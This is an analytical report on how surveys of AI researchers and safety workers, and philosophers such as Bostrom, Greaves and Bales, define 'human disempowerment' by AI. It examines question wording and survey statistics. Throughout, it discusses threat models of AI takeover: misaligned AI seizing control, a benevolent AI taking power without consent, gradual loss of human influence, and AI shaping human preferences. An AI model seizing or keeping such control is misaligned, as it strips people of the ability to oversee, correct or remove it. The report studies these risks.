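# How surveys and forecasts define "human disempowerment" by AI

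## What a question about human disempowerment has to settle

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means humanity's loss of control over its own future. Survey researchers, forecasters and AI companies often name it beside human extinction as one of the worst results advanced AI could have, and many published probabilities of an AI catastrophe cover both. Extinction means the same thing to everyone, but people can lose control to a cruel ruler or a kind one, and question writers often don't specify which they mean.

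Suppose an AI that serves human values takes permanent control of the world. People didn't choose it and can't remove it, but they live long, comfortable lives, mostly as they please. This is benevolent AI rule. Now suppose two forecasters both give benevolent AI rule a 30% chance and extinction 5%, and expect people to stay in charge otherwise (the numbers are invented). Both answer a question that the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first forecaster thinks a species that can never again choose its rulers has been permanently and severely disempowered, and answers 35%. The second takes "similarly" to mean about as bad as extinction, doesn't think benevolent AI rule is that bad, and answers 5%. Anyone who saw only their answers would think they disagreed about what AI will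 do, when they only interpreted the question differently.

The first forecaster has read the question as control-based, so whether an outcome counts as disempowerment depends on who holds power, even if things go well. The second has given it a value-based reading, in which the test is how much of what matters is lost, regardless of who holds power.

### Existential catastrophe as lost potential

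The value-based approach is usually expressed through the idea of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, narrows this to the potential for "desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, refers to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, judges Ord's definition and Bostrom's 2013 definition essentially equivalent.

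None of these definitions mentions control. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over the world by force or other means, meets them only if humanity loses most of its potential as a result.

Bostrom's 2013 classification of existential risks has four classes. Humanity might go extinct before it reaches technological maturity, which means roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It might survive but never reach maturity. It might reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", which Bostrom calls flawed realization, or start well and ruin its prospects later. Under benevolent AI rule, people survive and technology presumably matures, so the question is whether the outcome is a flawed realization. "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put things right afterwards, and permanent rule could well meet that condition.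 "Dismally" means that the future holds only a small part of the value it could have held. Knowing who governs is not enough to decide that, and Bostrom accepts that classifying a scenario this way takes a value judgment. One of the examples is a future in which machines replace biological minds but lack consciousness, so great wealth exists with nobody to enjoy it. The machines' power brings that future about, but the flaw is the lack of conscious experience.

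Ord likewise equates losing our potential with "getting locked into a bad set of futures": a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a dystopia of little or no value. Benevolent AI rule also locks in a set of futures, but by hypothesis that set is not bad.

These definitions also use "humanity" more broadly than ordinary speech does. Bostrom uses it for Earth-originating intelligent life, because the biological species need not match what we have reason to value. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a similar remark by Ord, that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. Greaves adds that AI replacing *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AI was intelligent and sentient. An AI ruler might therefore belong to the "humanity" whose potential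 is at stake, but a survey question about "the human species" excludes that reading.

Greaves also examines definitions in terms of expected value, and these show where control can get in. Let V be the value of the future, C the event under discussion, and X the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. On one candidate definition, C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

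where E[V] is the expected value of the future on present evidence and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α and finds 50% reasonable too. In words, the event must cost a large fraction of what extinction would cost. (Greaves leans towards a variant that counts only what C brings about, so that merely learning of a disaster is not itself a disaster.)

Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 and its value after extinction is 0. A forecaster who cares mainly about welfare might value benevolent AI rule at 90, a loss of 10, which is not a catastrophe. Someone who prizes self-government might value it at 40, and the loss of 60 is a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. A third person, who is pessimistic enough about our present prospects to put E[V] at 30, would also value AI rule at 40 but call it an improvement. Human control affects these judgments only through the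 weight each person gives it in V. Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI among possible examples of an existential eucatastrophe, an event as good as existential catastrophes are bad.

Control does matter indirectly. Bostrom argues that we may be badly confused about what is worth wanting, so there is great value in keeping the ability to recognize value and steer towards it. On this argument, giving up control is dangerous because the values that the AI serves might turn out to be the wrong ones. Ord begins his treatment of AI, which ran in part as Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), by observing that humanity now controls its own fate and chimpanzees do not control theirs. He lists the disempowerment in *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's story about robots that protect people so thoroughly that they leave them nothing to do, among the ways that a well-meant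 attempt at utopia could go "terribly wrong". But Ord offers it as an example of an AI with a flawed copy of human values, so it does not settle what to call an AI that got them right.

### Power over, power to

The definitions of catastrophe may cover control only briefly, but an account of disempowerment should cover it in more detail. The philosopher Adam Bales gives such an account in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), though he mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is undesirable.

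Bales distinguishes two meanings of power. One party has "power over" another to the extent that it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Someone always loses when one party holds illegitimate power over another, but a party can gain power to without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and the ability to do more with it, and the patients gain too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power to, because money, computers and energy help with almost any goal. It does not directly follow that humans will lose power, and Bales thinks the quick inference relies on confusing the two meanings. Longer arguments can connect the two claims, for instance by supposing that an AI has goals so open-ended that it wants every available resource, but Bales considers the existing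 case for such premises speculative.

Bales then distinguishes three ways people can be worse off with respect to power. Domination is being subject to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the power to build a flourishing life by getting food and shelter, forming friendships, and doing something meaningful. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

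For most of the paper, Bales assumes that the AI systems have no concern for human flourishing, and so does not study benevolent AI rule. The terms still apply to that case, and applying them leads to three different answers for a population that is well served but does not rule.

Such people are disenfranchised because AI makes the decisions that shape their civilization, but they are not incapacitated. They have what they need for good lives, possibly more than anyone has today.

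Whether a benevolent AI would dominate people is harder to settle. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honorable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them, because they consent and the coach acts for their good. A benevolent AI would also act for people's good, but if it simply took control, it would lack their consent. Bales traces a stricter view to the philosophers Philip Pettit and Robert Sparrow, on which the ability to control people illegitimately is enough for domination, even if no one ever uses it. On this view, a benevolent AI would dominate people because it could disregard their interests at any time and they could do nothing about it.

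Bales also describes a case in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. Humans run their own society but have no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves somewhat open whether it is human *disempowerment*, because the word seems more reasonable the more undesirable we find the arrangement. This is a problem for anyone who wants a neutral vocabulary, because even in a paper that tries to set aside whether disempowerment is bad, that judgment affects how a borderline case is labeled.

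### Loss of influence as the catastrophe

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, and that it could happen without any AI seizing power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think, much as rentier states do now. Firms and countries that insist on keeping humans involved fall behind those that do not. Losing influence over one system also weakens people's influence over the others, since economic power buys political influence. All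 of this may happen while each AI does just what its users ask, so on this argument, aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. In relative disempowerment, they may stay rich, and only their share of influence shrinks. The relatively disempowered state they describe comes close to benevolent AI rule. Crime falls, public services improve, and the government might even look benevolent, but citizens can no longer affect what it does. They write that the economic version would mean "an enormous loss of human potential" even if quality of life never fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing.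 They cite Ord, for whom lost potential means confinement to bad futures, but they treat the ability to choose as part of the potential.

The paper is less clear about whether rule by a truly benevolent AI would be a catastrophe. In its relative scenario, the economy ends up serving goals that are irrelevant to humans, so value is lost along with control. The last of its six core claims mentions existential catastrophe only after disempowerment reaches a point where people may be unable to sustain themselves. The paper also defines alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, which benevolent AI rule could do. Every permanent loss of influence is a catastrophe according to the abstract, but a reader who relies on the mechanism the paper describes may count the loss as one because of what is likely to follow.

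Greaves describes a general pattern that fits this disagreement, in which people replace the evaluative terms in a definition with descriptive ones that pick out the cases they care about. This can help focus attention on the most important cases, but the choice of description depends on their own beliefs about values and facts, and others may think the two definitions differ widely. "Humans permanently lose control to AI" is a good stand-in for "the future loses most of its value" if one believes that the two nearly always go together. The second forecaster gives benevolent AI rule a 30% chance, and so does not believe this.

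### The choices behind every wording

Anyone who writes a question about disempowerment makes the following choices, if only by leaving them to the respondent.

- Whose power? It could be that of all humans, most humans, elected governments, or any humans at all. Bales's disenfranchisement excludes even "the dictatorial whims of a single human", so a world under one human tyrant does not qualify. Bales also remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control is a different matter from the loss of democratic control.

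- How much of it? Humans who keep Earth and lose the galaxy have lost almost everything or almost nothing, depending on whether the measure is the share of all resources or life as people live it. Value-based wordings need a threshold too, and the gap between 50% and 90% in Greaves's formula is wide enough to change the verdict.

- For how long? Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of eventual overthrow, and thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe. A literal reading of "permanent" would exclude it. Permanence is also hard to observe. In another of Greaves's cases only the dictators' inner circle knows that AI has made the regime impossible to dislodge, and everyone else goes on reasonably hoping.

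- By what cause? Bales reserves "AI takeover" for AI systems that actively seize power. That leaves out a group of humans who use AI to seize it, and also a world that AI has made too complicated for people to steer. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a loss that nobody, human or machine, need intend.

- With or without consent? The basketball coach has it and a usurper does not. There are murkier cases in between: in *Gradual Disempowerment* firms and governments hand over one task after another willingly, without anyone having agreed to the total.

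- Must the outcome be bad? Words such as "severe" and "catastrophe" suggest so without quite saying it. Even extinction is less simple than it looks, since Bostrom counts all premature human extinction as existential catastrophe and denies that being bad, all things considered, is part of the definition.

- Who judges? It might be the respondent, the author of the question, or the people who live under the new arrangement. Greaves accepts that, on a definition that uses an evaluator's evidence, the same event can be a catastrophe relative to one evaluator and not to another. The verdict of those living under AI rule has a problem of its own, because AI systems could shape human beliefs and preferences, a possibility that Bales treats as a close relative of disenfranchisement. Contented subjects may be content because their ruler made them so.

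### Five test outcomes

Five outcomes, all of them permanent, bring these choices into the open.

1. Extinction. AI causes the death of every human being and leaves nothing of comparable worth in their place. Control-based and value-based wordings both count it.

2. Misaligned takeover with human survivors. AI systems whose goals do not match human values take control and leave some people alive with a tiny share of the world's resources. The survivors might even be comfortable. They have lost control, and by Bostrom's measure humanity has lost most of its potential as well, but a question about deaths or living standards could miss this outcome entirely.

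3. Benevolent AI rule without consent. An AI aligned with humanity at large, meaning that its goals match the values of people in general, takes control that nobody offered it and uses it well. A control-based wording counts this. A value-based wording does not, unless self-government makes up a large part of what the judge thinks matters.

4. Chosen handover. People deliberately and permanently transfer control to AIs that share their values. Life afterwards is as good as in outcome 3, and the difference lies in the consent. A wording about who holds power at the end counts it, while a wording about AI seizing power does not. Bostrom's remark about a perfectly reliable genie applies here: even if everyone agreed on the wish, humanity could still pick a future that only looked like the best one.

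5. Permanent rule by a few people through obedient AI. The AI is aligned, but with its owners and not with anybody else. Humans still hold power, so a question about humanity losing control to AI leaves this out, although most people have no more say than the survivors in outcome 2. Bostrom raised the case in 2002, imagining a small group that controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, and made the verdict depend on what that group values.

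## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but it does not seem to have published the 2024 results, so the latest published numbers are from the 2023 survey. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon, in reply to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* In October 2025 she again promised them "soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026.

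Opinion may have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only about 35% chose a slower pace when asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions are too different to measure a change, but the 2023 results are best read as a record of what researchers thought that year.

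### How "disempowerment" entered the survey

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. AI Impacts has kept this question ever since. Another team used the same five categories in a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers and got a median of 2% for "extremely bad".

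This wording is value-based, so respondents could put benevolent AI rule at either end of the scale, depending on how much they care about self-government.

The 2022 survey repeated the 2016 one with a couple of new questions (Grace 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*). Two questions now contained the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was about "future AI advances" causing this outcome, and the other was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. In 2023, AI Impacts added a third, which repeats the question about AI advances but limits it to the next 100 years.

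Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the phrase is broader than extinction because the team cares about scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity", even if some people are still alive. This is sensible, because a question about literal extinction would miss a misaligned takeover with survivors. It also points towards the value-based reading, since few people would call a long and happy future under a kind ruler the end of humanity. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also lean towards this reading in the journal version of the 2023 results, published in October 2025. They say they asked these questions to clarify views on the "extremely bad" scenarios, and their abstract describes the answers as chances of "outcomes as bad as human extinction".

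But elsewhere in the FAQ, Grace refers to outcomes that are "similarly extremely bad or disempowering to humanity", which includes outcomes that are disempowering but not extremely bad. Respondents did not see any of these explanations when they took the survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) estimates on its opening page that the questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, and asks there for "current best guesses". AI Impacts defined HLMI with some care, even telling respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", but did not define disempowerment.

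Reports of the results also tend to leave out disempowerment. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) puts the answers under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and its table caption calls them estimates of the probability "that AI causes human extinction". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sums up the news headlines of January 2024 as variations on the theme that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

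Grace accepts in the FAQ that this shorthand can mislead, and sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a low share of the probability. Some respondents mentioned other risks in free-text answers, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other things. The evidence is thin, as Grace's wording suggests. If that share is low, though, most of what the public knows as an extinction estimate depends on what respondents took "disempowerment" to mean.

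### The 2023 survey

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It had 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and heard from 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey covered two of the six venues and had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%.

Every respondent got the question about the overall impact of HLMI. Near the end of the survey, each got one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. About half got the one about AI advances with no time limit, called the any-cause question here, and about a quarter got each of the other two.

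| Question | 2022: answers | 2022: median, mean | 2023: answers | 2023: median, mean | 2023: share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances (any cause) | 149 | 5%, 15.7% | 1,321 | 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 162 | 10%, 20.5% | 661 | 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 655 | 5%, 14.4% | 41% |
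| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming HLMI | 559 | 5%, 14% | 2,704 | 5%, 9% | 38% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Disagreement about AI or about what the question means could produce this pattern. The two forecasters at the start of this report have identical expectations, but one answers 35% and the other 5%. In a hypothetical survey where 30% of respondents answered like the first and 70% like the second, the median would be 5% and the mean 14%. The median can therefore stay at 5% even when a large minority interprets the question differently.

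### A part that scores higher than the whole

The inability-to-control question covers only some of the catastrophes that the any-cause question covers, because a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI systems is also caused by AI advances. The any-cause question also includes, for example, a small group deliberately using obedient AI to kill or subjugate everyone else. The probability for inability to control therefore cannot be higher than the probability for any cause, yet the mean estimate is 19.4% for inability to control and 16.2% for any cause.

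Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs on average, and the gap must come from chance or from the wording.

The preprint gives standard deviations of 23 points for the any-cause answers and 26 points for the inability-to-control answers, which is enough to work out how likely chance is. The standard error of the difference between the means is

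√(23²/1321 + 26²/661) = √(0.40 + 1.02) ≈ 1.2 points

The difference of 3.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors. If the two wordings really had the same average, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points in the same direction, but only about 1.8 standard errors because the groups were much smaller. Weighting the two years by their precision gives a gap of about 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

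The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the effect, because the share of respondents who answered 10% or more rises only from 47% to 51%. People favor round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other once that share passes half.

On the other hand, the wording raised the mean by at least 3.2 points, because the answers about inability to control should have been lower than the any-cause answers, not equal to them. If a fifth of the any-cause probability comes from people misusing AI that they control, the average for inability to control should have been about 13%, and the wording added more than 6 points.

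At least three things could explain this. The first, which is unrelated to disempowerment, is that people often think an event is more likely once they can picture how it would happen. "Human inability to control" AI gives them something to picture, while "future AI advances" is vague.

Some respondents may also have read the question as conditional, because "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound like a fact about the future. They would then have estimated only the chance that this inability leads to catastrophe. Someone who sees a 30% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do, should answer 12%, but would answer 40% on this reading.

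The most relevant explanation is that mentioning control may push respondents towards the control-based reading of "disempowerment". On that reading, people who are permanently unable to control the AI systems that run the world are already severely disempowered, so the cause all but guarantees the effect. A respondent who expects benevolent AI rule might count it as disempowerment when asked about "inability to control" but not when asked about "AI advances".

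The published averages aren't enough to determine which of these explanations is right, so the anomaly doesn't prove that respondents disagree about what disempowerment is. But a few words in this question raised the answers when logically they should have lowered them, so a difference of a few points between this survey and one with another wording is weak evidence of what researchers believe.

Wording had much larger effects elsewhere in the same survey. The aggregate forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047, but it does not reach a 50% chance of "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, until 2116. Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising because the two events seem so similar, and they do not know what causes it.

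The mean was lower with the 100-year limit (14.4%) than without it (16.2%), as it logically should be. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so it might be chance. Either respondents expect most of the danger within a century, or many didn't think much about the time frame.

Grace cites the similar answers to all these questions as evidence that the finding is robust. It is robust in that the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to something very bad or very disempowering, whichever version AI Impacts used. But the three versions differ only in the cause and the time limit. All of them contain the same phrase about disempowerment, so comparing them won't reveal whether researchers understand that phrase in different ways.

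### Which outcomes the phrase covers

Both readings of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" are reasonable, and each word leaves some room.

"Similarly" could mean nearly as complete a loss of power as extinction, or about as bad an outcome.

Most of the ambiguity comes from the word "severe." It modifies "disempowerment," and a severe loss of power is just a very large one, which favors the control-based reading. But people rarely call something severe if it does them no harm, and the word's place next to "extinction" strengthens the suggestion of harm.

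The word "permanent" excludes an AI that takes charge in an emergency and later steps down. Someone who believes that people care deeply about governing themselves may expect an AI with human values to give power back, and so may think permanent benevolent rule is unlikely. Someone who thinks people would happily give up the burden of governing themselves has less reason to expect this, and so, on the control-based reading, could give a higher probability of disempowerment despite minding the loss of control less.

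"Of the human species" could refer to humans as a group or to most individual humans, which matters for rule by a few people.

The table applies both readings to the three test outcomes on which they come apart, all of them permanent.

| Outcome | Any cause, control-based reading | Any cause, value-based reading | Inability to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Benevolent AI rule without consent | Counts | Does not count, unless self-government is most of what matters | Counts on the control-based reading only, with the same exception |
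| 4. Chosen handover to AIs that share people's values | Counts, unless consent means that nobody has been disempowered | Does not count, with the same exception | Probably does not count, since people gave up control that they had |
| 5. Rule by a few people through obedient AI | Counts only if "the human species" means most humans | Depends on what the rulers value | Does not count, since some humans do control the AI |

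The word "causing" is also ambiguous when people choose to hand over control to AI. A respondent might say that AI advances caused the outcome because they made the handover possible, or that people caused it because they chose it.

Rule by a few people deserves more attention than it gets in the wording, because AI researchers are very worried about a similar scenario. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Grace and colleagues rank this scenario third by extreme concern. The scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce the role of humans in decisions ranks second from last.

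These ratings combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, and an authoritarian government with AI would not necessarily be permanent. Still, a researcher who mainly fears a permanent dictatorship has no clear way to express that fear when asked about the disempowerment of the human species.

AI Impacts tests its questions by having trial respondents think aloud about what a question means and how they would answer it, which could show how people understand the phrase. Yet Grace lists among the survey's main limitations that it is "not entirely clear" which extremely bad outcomes experts have in mind.

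### Disempowerment compared with "extremely bad"

Because the same people answered the overall-impact question, their answers offer another way to look for control-based readings. If everyone read the disempowerment questions in the value-based way, the probability of extinction or disempowerment should be no higher than the probability of an "extremely bad" impact, since any future as bad as extinction is surely extremely bad. If anything, it should be lower, because the impact question is conditional on HLMI, and an AI catastrophe is presumably less likely without HLMI.

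The any-cause mean is 16.2%, while the mean for "extremely bad" is 9%. One would expect this gap if some respondents counted futures in which humans lose power but things go tolerably or even well. Respondents may have placed some of those futures under "on balance bad", which had a mean of 18%, and others higher up the scale.

The answer format could also explain the gap, since people who have to divide 100% among five categories may give less to each than they would if asked about it alone. The change between years is harder to explain this way. From 2022 to 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the any-cause mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. If the two questions measured the same fear, both means should have fallen. This is only weak evidence that they measure different fears, because the any-cause mean for 2022 rests on just 149 answers, with a standard error of 1.8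 points, and AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023.

Grace and colleagues compare the same questions and emphasize that the medians are close, which they suggest may be because most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or severe disempowerment. That could well be true, but it wouldn't follow that most futures with disempowerment are extremely bad. Whether to treat the answers as probabilities of a catastrophe depends on that second claim.

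AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone can check each respondent's answers. For example, a respondent might give extinction or disempowerment 35%, but give "extremely bad" and "on balance bad" a combined 10%. Unless that respondent was careless, they must think that humanity can be permanently and severely disempowered without the result being bad. Counting such respondents would give a rough idea of how common the control-based reading is.

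### Complaints about the framing

Several researchers told Scientific American that the survey was slanted towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. Dietterich thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Van Erven complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, the AI's capabilities, or a timeframe.

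Others objected to the choice of people surveyed. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and guessed that junior researchers who get less email were more likely to respond. Critics also pointed to funding from organizations tied to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI. Grace told the magazine that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

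Dietterich's point about HLMI applies only to the "extremely bad" question, where respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist. The three disempowerment questions didn't include that assumption, and all three produced higher means, so the assumption can't explain the higher numbers.

Grace's 2025 FAQ mainly addresses the concern that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Half of respondents got a question about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject only a little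 or very little, the median answer to the disempowerment questions was still 5%.

Mitchell was right that senior people respond less. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average researcher. But 59% of those who responded gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among respondents with twenty or more years in their current field.

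*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like this one may instead overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

These replies are persuasive evidence that a small group of activists did not produce the 5% median. They do less to answer van Erven's complaint that the scenarios were vague. The finding about people who had hardly thought about the subject might even strengthen that complaint, since those people are the least likely to have had a settled idea of "disempowerment" beforehand, and so had to get one from the question. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues accept the general point that if small changes in framing lead to large changes in answers, the aggregate answer to any one question is not an accurate guide. They defend the estimates as educated guesses to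 set beside other evidence. Grace adds in the FAQ that policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that hearing from many informed people is better than relying on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

### The Harvard event survey

A 2026 survey at a Harvard event reused the AI Impacts question with an added "unimpeded" condition and got a mean of 50.5%. The added condition is the main reason this figure can't be compared with the 16.2% from 2023 to measure a change in expert opinion.

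AI Impacts asked what respondents think will happen, including whatever they expect from regulation, safety research or a public backlash. "Unimpeded" tells people to set such obstacles aside. If D is extinction or disempowerment and U is an unimpeded path for AI, the probabilities are related by

P(D) = P(D | U) × P(U) + P(D | not U) × P(not U)

A respondent might think there is a 25% chance that nothing gets in AI's way, and that D has a 50% chance in that case and a 5% chance otherwise. They would answer 50% at the Harvard event, but their answer to the original question would be 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75, or about 16%, which is almost exactly the AI Impacts mean. The difference in questions could therefore explain the whole gap between the surveys, even if respondents to both held the same views.

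The respondents differ too. AI Impacts wrote to nearly everyone who had published at six venues, whereas people choose to attend an event, often because the subject already interests or worries them. The familiar 5% is also a median, so it isn't comparable with a mean.

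## Surveys of people who work on AI safety

An AI researcher may not have thought about what "disempowerment" means before seeing the word in a survey. People who work on AI safety usually have, but they don't agree on its meaning either. The clearest evidence comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading figures in work on existential risk.

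In February 2026 the organizers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine attendees let the organizers publish their answers. These ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34.1%, and nine were 70% or higher.

Both averages are far above those in AI Impacts' surveys, but the summit organizers also changed the question. AI Impacts asked about "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by AI. Conjecture, an AI safety company, reused that phrase in a survey that 23 of its staff answered in April 2023, to make the results comparable with other people's. The summit organizers kept only "permanent". Without "similarly" and "severe", only the word "extinction" beside it suggests that the outcome has to be bad, which makes the control-based reading easier to adopt. The organizers also didn't mention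 AI, so the answers cover extinction from any cause. One respondent attributed most of their probability to the knock-on effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war.

### How summit attendees read the question

The organizers published six comments on this question. The table sorts them by whether the respondent would count benevolent AI rule without consent (test outcome 3) and a chosen handover to AIs that share people's values (test outcome 4).

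| The comment, in brief | 3. Benevolent AI rule | 4. Chosen handover |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't disempowerment if "reflected human preferences maintain a major influence on the future" | Does not count | Does not count |
| Disempowerment means that humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive; deliberately empowering successors who keep many of them is different | Does not count | Does not count |
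| Extinction is below 10%, but there is a significant chance of disempowerment, which may not make the future bad | Counts | Probably counts |
| Competition will lead to superintelligence, and it's hard to see how humans could keep control of it | Probably counts | Unclear |
| Ceding control will probably go badly, whatever the alignment method | Probably counts, but is unlikely to happen | Probably counts, but is unlikely to happen |
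| "Permanent human disempowerment" is hard to define | Unclear | Unclear |

Reflected preferences are what people would want after careful thought. The first respondent cares whether those preferences shape the future, even if people don't do the shaping themselves. On this view, people remain empowered under a benevolent AI that carries out their reflected preferences, even though they can't remove it. The respondent adds that this holds "even if humans as they exist today aren't around", perhaps with much-altered descendants in mind.

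The second respondent reaches the same verdicts by a different rule, which counts a future as disempowerment only if humans lose control and "few to none" of our values survive. A future in which "many" survive is not disempowerment, but the rule doesn't settle whether one that keeps about half of them is. Consent may also matter to this person, since the exception they describe is for successors that people empower deliberately. If so, benevolent AI rule would be harder for them to classify than the table suggests.

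The third respondent gives the plainest version of the control-based reading. Their answer includes some probability of outcomes they wouldn't necessarily call a catastrophe, so reporting the summit's 25% as the chance of an existential catastrophe misdescribes what this person believes. The fourth bases their answer directly on losing control, without saying what a superintelligence would do with its power.

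The choice of reading hardly changes the fifth respondent's estimate, because someone who thinks that giving up control nearly always ends badly assigns little probability to benevolent AI rule or a happy handover. The sixth respondent asks how much most of us control what we do with our time even today. That question treats disempowerment as something that happens to individuals in their daily lives, and on that view many people are already disempowered.

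Two of the six exclude benevolent AI rule, and between one and three include it. These proportions may not hold for all 59 respondents, because the organizers chose which comments to publish, people who noticed the ambiguity were probably more likely to comment on it, and nobody counted how many respondents held each reading. The organizers also didn't publish the comments alongside the commenters' probabilities, so readers can't check whether those with the control-based reading gave higher answers.

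None of the six mentions permanent rule by a few people through obedient AI (test outcome 5). The omission is surprising because the organizers also asked which problems should get more or fewer resources from people working on existential risk, and support was strongest for work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more to go to it, while on average they leaned slightly towards giving less to misaligned AI takeover. Those answers partly reflect which problems people think others neglect, so they don't rank the dangers. But, as in AI Impacts' surveys, the wording leaves it unclear whether respondents' probabilities include the risk that most of them wanted more work on.

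The organizers acknowledge that the sample leans towards people who had already decided that existential risk deserves their attention. One critic argued that the organizers invited people partly because they shared a certain cluster of views, then pointed them to memos in which prominent members of that cluster urged more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The organizers then polled them, the critic said, and presented the results as what leaders in the field think. An organizer conceded the point about who attends, but replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

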